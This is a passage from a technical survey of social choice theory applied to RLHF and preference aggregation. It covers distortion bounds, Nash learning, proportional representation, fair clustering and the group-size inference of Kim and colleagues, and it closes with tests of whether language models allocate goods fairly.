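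Xiao and colleagues prove that Pareto efficiency and majority consistency still fail under their assumption, and they call the good result "largely incidental" because it comes from saving money on labels. They recommend that developers with several labels per pair take the majority label first, which satisfies all four properties when rankings are complete and scores are unconstrained. Ge and colleagues found that the same loss violates Pareto efficiency when scores are weighted sums, but the two results are consistent because they concern different reward models.

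### How much satisfaction can RLHF lose?

Axioms show that a rule can go wrong but not by how much. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses distortion to measure the loss in the trained model's average utility.

In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. When comparing two responses, a user picks y over z with probability σ(η × (utility of y − utility of z)), where η measures how reliably people pick what they like better. If someone picks a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, η is about 4.6. The developers see the comparisons but do not know how many kinds of user there are or what each kind wants.

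The noise is useful because it makes the vote totals partly reflect how much people care. In the earlier example with 100 voters, A won because 51 slightly preferred it, while 49 strongly preferred B. With η = 4.6, the 51 pick A only 52% of the time, while the 49 pick B 99% of the time, so B now wins about 73% of the comparisons. People with weak preferences choose almost at random, and their votes mostly cancel out. As a result, distortion no longer has to grow with the number of responses. The Borda count, whose distortion is unbounded in the classical setting, now has distortion of at most order η².

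Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 2.3% of users value one response at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values that response at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. With η = 4.6, every pair splits almost exactly 50–50, so the comparisons cannot reveal which response is special. It has an average utility of 0.023, about 2.3 times that of any other. Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

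(η/2) × (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η)),

which is about 2.34 here and close to η/2 when η is large.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound exactly. It skips the reward model and looks for a policy (a probability for each response) whose answers people prefer to any other policy's at least half the time. In practice, developers approximate this policy by training a model against versions of itself. For a fixed list of responses, the policy is the maximal lottery from voting theory. If one response beats all others, the lottery always picks it. In the earlier example with 23 voters, where A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, the lottery picks A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11.

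The proof uses the fact that the Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against the policy with the highest average utility. The logistic curve lies between two straight lines over the relevant range, so a win rate of at least half implies a minimum utility. The ratio of the two slopes is the bound above.

RLHF does worse than Nash learning in the worst case, though it may do better for a particular population. Without a limit on drift from the starting model, RLHF puts all its probability on the Borda winner. Its distortion is then at least about η when η is large, which is twice the best possible. The upper limit on this distortion is the square of the Nash bound, or about 5.5 when η = 4.6. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same distortion in this analysis.

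The limit on drift makes RLHF's worst case much worse. For example, if 96% of users value response a at 0.22, b at 0 and c at 1, while the other 4% value only b, and nearly all the comparisons involve c, then with η = 4.6, b beats c 4.9% of the time and a beats c 4.6% of the time. b therefore gets a slightly higher reward than a. Without a limit, RLHF would choose c, so this would do no harm. But if the starting model almost never gives c and splits its answers between a and b, the limit can rule out c while still allowing any mix of the other two. RLHF then moves toward b, even though b's average utility is 0.04 and a's is 0.21. In such cases, the ratio can grow exponentially with η. Nash learning keeps its guarantee when the comparison is with the best policy allowed to drift equally far.

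The example depends on people mostly judging a response that the starting model almost never gives. Developers often sample the responses for comparison from the starting model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do in that case; they know only that its distortion can still be about η. If developers choose the two responses in a pair jointly rather than independently, RLHF's distortion can have no limit. This could also affect Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

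All these bounds assume that weak preferences produce inconsistent choices. That seems reasonable when people struggle to tell two answers apart, but someone with a mild preference for a formal tone may choose it every time. Their labels would look the same as those of someone who cares deeply, so intensity can't be recovered from them. The analysis also treats one prompt at a time and leaves out generalization, the source of the failures that Ge and colleagues found.

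Others connected distortion with alignment before Gölz and colleagues, who cite several papers that use alignment to motivate work on distortion. One is *Metric Distortion with Elicited Pairwise Comparisons* (2024), by Ebadian, Halpern and Micha. Shah did not co-author that paper, but Gölz and colleagues cite his work when they ask how to measure fairness as well as average utility. They suggest his paper with Ebadian, Kahng and Peters on distortion and proportional fairness as one possible direction.

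## 2025 and 2026: giving minorities a proportional say

A rule with low distortion does well on average, but it can still give a minority nothing. Suppose 60 of a chatbot's 100 users dislike emojis in its answers, the other 40 enjoy them, and the developer can offer ten variants of the model. If the users vote on each variant separately, the 60 win every vote and all ten variants avoid emojis. Proportional representation requires that a group with shared preferences influence the outcome in proportion to its size, so six variants would avoid emojis and four would use them.

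The core gives the same result if users want as many variants as possible in their own style. Ten variants for 100 users is one for every ten people, so the 40 are entitled to choose four. If they had fewer, they could all do better by choosing four themselves. Once they have four and the majority has six, no group can use its own share to make all its members better off. But if each user needs only one good variant, a single emoji variant satisfies all 40, and a split of nine and one is also in the core. *Proportionally Representative Clustering* (2023) criticizes the core for missing a minimal requirement of proportionality and proposes a separate axiom to supply it.

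### One model for everyone

A developer who deploys a single model can't give different groups different variants. But the model could use emojis at random in 40% of its answers, or on a well-chosen 40% of prompts.

Dominik Peters, one of Shah's co-authors on distortion, favors spreading the influence across prompts. The emoji example comes from his *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), where he uses it to criticize the Berkeley proposal for merging a jury's rankings with a voting rule. Because the rule treats each prompt separately, the 60% win every time, and all the merged rankings disfavor emojis. Peters would instead track each rater across prompts. Phragmén's 1894 rule does this by favoring options that are popular with voters who have approved of few past decisions. If 30% of the voters always have some option they all approve of, the rule satisfies them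 in at least 30% of the rounds.

In preliminary evidence from millions of people's judgments about self-driving car crashes, Peters and his co-authors found that proportional rules reflected several moral perspectives, while Borda-style rules mostly followed the majority. The idea was untested for RLHF and needs datasets that record who gave each label. Peters warns that proportionality might be lost when developers fit the reward model or use it for training. He also asks what proportionality should mean when labels mix taste with correctness. People who enjoy emojis have a claim to see some, but that reasoning doesn't entitle people who believe a false answer to hear it 40% of the time.

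Kate Larson, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo and Google DeepMind, addressed the same problem in "Who decides what AI values?", a talk in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI Seminar Series*. In her abstract, she argues that averaging everyone's feedback into one model can silence minority voices, and she calls for formal aggregation mechanisms. Shah moderated the session, but the views in the abstract are Larson's.

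### Shah's work on clustering

Shah's closest work to this problem is on clustering, which divides data points into groups of similar points. Each point represents someone whose loss grows with their distance from the other members of their cluster or from its center. With n points and k clusters, any n/k points are enough to deserve their own cluster. A clustering is in the core if no such group could lower every member's loss by forming its own cluster. It is in the α-core if no such group could cut every member's loss by more than a factor of α.

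*Proportional Fairness in Non-Centroid Clustering* (Caragiannis, Micha and Shah, 2024) studies clusters without centers. Its main example is federated learning, where members want partners whose data resemble their own. With arbitrary losses, the core can be empty, even approximately. For example, suppose four people must be split into two clusters. Nobody wants to be with the fourth person, and each of the others wants exactly one partner: the first prefers the second, the second prefers the third, and the third prefers the first. Whoever ends up with the fourth person can always find someone who would leave their current partner to join them. Majority voting can produce the same kind of cycle.

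Fully justified representation is a slightly weaker condition. A group can object only if every member's new loss would be lower than the lowest loss any member has now. In the example, the person who would trade a second choice for a first choice already has a loss as low as their new partner's would be, so the pair cannot object.

A clustering that satisfies this condition always exists. The algorithm finds the group of at least n/k remaining points whose worst-off member has the lowest loss, makes it a cluster and repeats. If some group could object to the result, all its members would still have been available when the first of them was put in a cluster. The group's worst loss would have been lower than that cluster's, so the algorithm would not have picked that cluster.

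Finding the best group is computationally hard, so Caragiannis and his co-authors also analyze a fast method called Greedy Capture. It grows balls at the same speed around all the points. As soon as a ball contains n/k unassigned points, they become a cluster and the ball stops growing. If a point's loss is its distance to the farthest member of its cluster, the result is in the 2-core. If the loss is the average distance, the core guarantee weakens as clusters get larger, but fully justified representation still holds to within a factor of 4. On three real datasets, Greedy Capture was much fairer than two standard clustering methods and only modestly worse on the usual quality measures.

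In *Unifying Proportional Fairness in Centroid and Non-Centroid Clustering*, Cookson, Shah and Yu (2026) study clustering when people care about their cluster's center and its other members. Students in a class project, for instance, care about the topic and their teammates. It can be impossible to come within any fixed factor of the core for both concerns separately, so the paper adds each person's two losses together. With this combined loss, some clustering is always within a factor of 3 of the core, and a fast algorithm guarantees a factor of 3 + 2√3, about 6.5. No method can guarantee a factor below 2.

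The algorithm first builds clusters greedily, as above. A point may then move to a cluster where its loss is lower, unless the move would push an original member's loss above a fixed multiple of the worst loss in that cluster at the start. On real data, the clusterings were close to the exact core.

The examples in these papers are federated learning, facility location and class projects, not alignment. The connection to RLHF comes from Peters, who lists it alongside clustering as a use of proportional representation. If users were treated as points and model variants as centers, any tenth of the users with similar tastes would have some assurance of a variant that suits them. This is an inference from the theorems, and it requires a distance between people and models that obeys the triangle inequality.

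### Estimating group sizes from comparisons

Clustering also requires knowing each person's preferences, but RLHF data often consist of anonymous comparisons. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, try to infer group sizes from such data. They define a group as everyone with the same favorite response, and want the probability that the model gives that response to match the group's share of the population.

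Comparisons don't fully determine these shares. If half the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50 and nobody's favorite is B. Every pair also splits 50–50 if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, but then nobody's favorite is A.

But the data do set upper limits. People whose favorite is A choose it in every comparison, so their share can't exceed A's win rate against its toughest rival. Kim and colleagues call this limit u and set

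probability of y = u(y) / (sum of u over all responses).

In the earlier example, three annotators ranked A, B, C and two ranked B, C, A. The limits are 60% for A, 40% for B and zero for C. They add up to 100%, so the model gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, matching each response's share of first choices. Borda would pick B, and a Condorcet rule would pick A. When every pair splits 50–50, each of the three responses gets a third, even though one of them is nobody's favorite.

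Kim and colleagues prove that the method satisfies Pareto efficiency and three other axioms:

- **Monotonicity:** moving a response up in people's rankings never lowers its probability.
- **Population-proportional alignment:** each group's favorite gets at least some guaranteed fraction of the group's share.
- **Population-bounded manipulability:** a group with share w can't push its favorite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting its preferences.

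The guarantee can be weak. A group is guaranteed only a fraction of its fair share, equal to 1 divided by the sum of the limits, and no method based on comparisons can always guarantee more than 2/M with M responses. For 100 evenly matched responses, the fraction is 2%. Near-duplicates are a problem here too. If someone adds a paraphrase of B to the five-annotator example, both versions have a limit of 40%, and together they get 57% of the probability instead of 40%.

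Proportionality also conflicts with Condorcet consistency, which would give a probability of 1 to the response that beats all others and leave the minority with nothing. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that multiplies each u by an exponential function of u. The method is proportional when the setting is zero, and as the setting increases, the probability concentrates on the response with the best worst-case win rate, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

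They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and then on a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B. In the table, "lowest share" is the smallest ratio of a favorite's probability to its group's size, so 100% would be perfect proportionality. The win rate is against a random choice for the films and against the untrained model in the other tests.

| Test | Method | Win rate | Lowest share |
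|---|---|---|---|
| Films | RLHF | 77.8% | 0% |
| Films | Proportional | 59.9% | 49% |
| Favorite colors | DPO | 85.7% | 0% |
| Favorite colors | Proportional | 61.6% | 9% |
| Level of expertise | DPO | 77.0% | 13% |
| Level of expertise | Proportional | 76.1% | 14% |
| Writing style | DPO | 84.8% | 38% |
| Writing style | Proportional | 84.0% | 50% |

The film results show the trade-off clearly, but the evidence from language models is weaker. The color preferences were simulated, and in the last two tests GPT-4.1 both supplied the comparisons and classified the trained model's answers.

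*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), by Halpern, Micha, Procaccia and Itai Shapira, keeps several reward models instead of one policy. The ensemble is calibrated if, for each pair of responses, the share of reward models that score the first higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. For example, six of ten reward models could penalize emojis and four could reward them. Each would be used to train a separate policy with a coherent point of view. The paper proves that on the order of 1/ε reward models are enough for an average error of ε, and that the ensemble can leave out extreme outliers and stay nearly calibrated.

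This method also works without information about who the annotators are or which groups they belong to, so it faces the same ambiguity. In the 50–50 example, an ensemble with the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A fits the comparisons perfectly, and so does one with B, A, C and C, A, B. Only data that link several answers from the same person can show which viewpoints exist.

### If each person's preferences are known

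Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, start from that richer kind of data and ask how to combine individual preferences once someone has collected them. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and that the model always chooses between two answers. They summarize a model by its impact, which is the average over all questions of

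(features of the first answer − features of the second) × (probability of choosing the first − ½).

A person's welfare is the sum of the impact's components, each multiplied by that person's weight for the corresponding feature. A welfare of zero means the model serves them no better than a coin flip. Welfare is a complicated function of the model's parameters but a linear function of its impact, and the possible impacts form a convex set. Maximizing total welfare is therefore a standard linear optimization problem, and a developer can add a guarantee for any person or group as one more linear constraint.

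Suppose 60 people want one answer to a single question and 40 want the other, all equally strongly. Maximizing total welfare always gives the 60 their answer. A random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows their choice, gives the 60 their answer 60% of the time. Requiring that nobody be worse off than with a coin flip forces a 50–50 split, which gives the 40 more than a proportional say.

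A random dictatorship is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can give every person the same welfare as a random dictatorship, exactly or as closely as desired, so there is no need to train a model for each person and draw one at random. This is a good answer to what proportionality could mean for one deployed model, although the match holds for welfare averaged over all questions and not necessarily for each question.

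The lottery doesn't account for how much people care. It would still split 60–40 if the minority cared ten times as much, and its distortion is unbounded. It also doesn't allow trades that would help both groups. Suppose the groups disagree on two questions, and each cares three times as much about a different one. If each group decides the question it cares about more, both do better than with coin flips, whereas the minority does worse under the lottery than with coin flips.

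Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that ordinary RLHF is closer to a lottery than its critics suggest. If the questions in training and deployment have the same distribution, the fitted model has the same impact as picking a random labeler for each question and following their choice. Kim and colleagues find that RLHF can give minorities no say. The results are compatible because they describe different policies. Wojtowicz and colleagues study a policy that chooses with the fitted Bradley–Terry probabilities, like the β = 1 case that reproduced a 70–30 split, while Kim and colleagues study one that maximizes the reward with no limit on drift.

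The paper compares these rules on human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. For the chatbot responses, it fits a preference for each of 2,387 annotators, using 15 features. RLHF, the random dictatorship and maximizing total welfare all leave some annotators worse off than random choices would. Welfare floors prevent this but lower average welfare, mostly because of the protection they give a few people. These results are calculated from fitted preferences, and no chatbot was trained on them. They also depend on the assumption, shared by Gölz and colleagues, that weak preferences produce inconsistent choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should set the floors and the weights.

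### Asking a model to be fair

Developers could tell a language model to treat everyone fairly instead of using the formulas. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, tested what models do with such an instruction. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro a list of people, a list of indivisible goods and each person's value for each good. The models had to return an allocation without any reasoning. The tests included thousands of random cases and 4,835 real ones from Spliddit.org, a website that helps people divide things.

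The main test of fairness was envy-freeness up to one good, which requires that any envy disappear after removing some single item from the envied person's bundle. A score of 100% means that an allocation passes. The paper compares the models with an algorithm that maximizes the product of everyone's utilities:

| Method | Average fairness score | Total utility, relative to the maximum |
|---|---|---|
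| GPT-4o | 35% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 94% |
| Product of utilities | 100% | 86% |

When fairness and total utility conflicted, the models mostly chose total utility, whether they were dividing heirlooms among siblings or machines among corporate teams. They were fairer on the real cases. When there were as many goods as people, they were also fairer and tended to give each person one item.

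Defining the fairness condition in the prompt helped somewhat, but the scores still fell as the conflict grew. GPT-4o and Gemini stopped making this trade-off only when the prompt described a purely mathematical problem, with no mention of fairness or of allocating goods. Claude still favored total utility even then. The paper recommends that anyone steering a model toward a particular standard state it as a mathematical objective and leave out the word "fairness".

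This is a reason not to let a model decide what is fair for people without giving it a standard. A model that favors total utility gives more to people who report larger numbers, so people have a reason to exaggerate. It isn't clear, though, how much of the result comes from the models' values and how much from their limited ability to solve the problem without reasoning. An earlier version, *Don't Try This at Home*, attributed its results to the models' ability and concluded that they weren't ready to divide goods on their own. All three models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

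The paper has no human comparison group and says that people will also have to judge the allocations. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, do compare models with human preferences, though mainly on ten hand-made problems. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) tests whether 11 models, including two reasoning models, perceive a given bundle as fair. Most of them applied the proportionality standard from fair division. The smallest models barely distinguished between standards of fairness, and larger ones did so more sharply.
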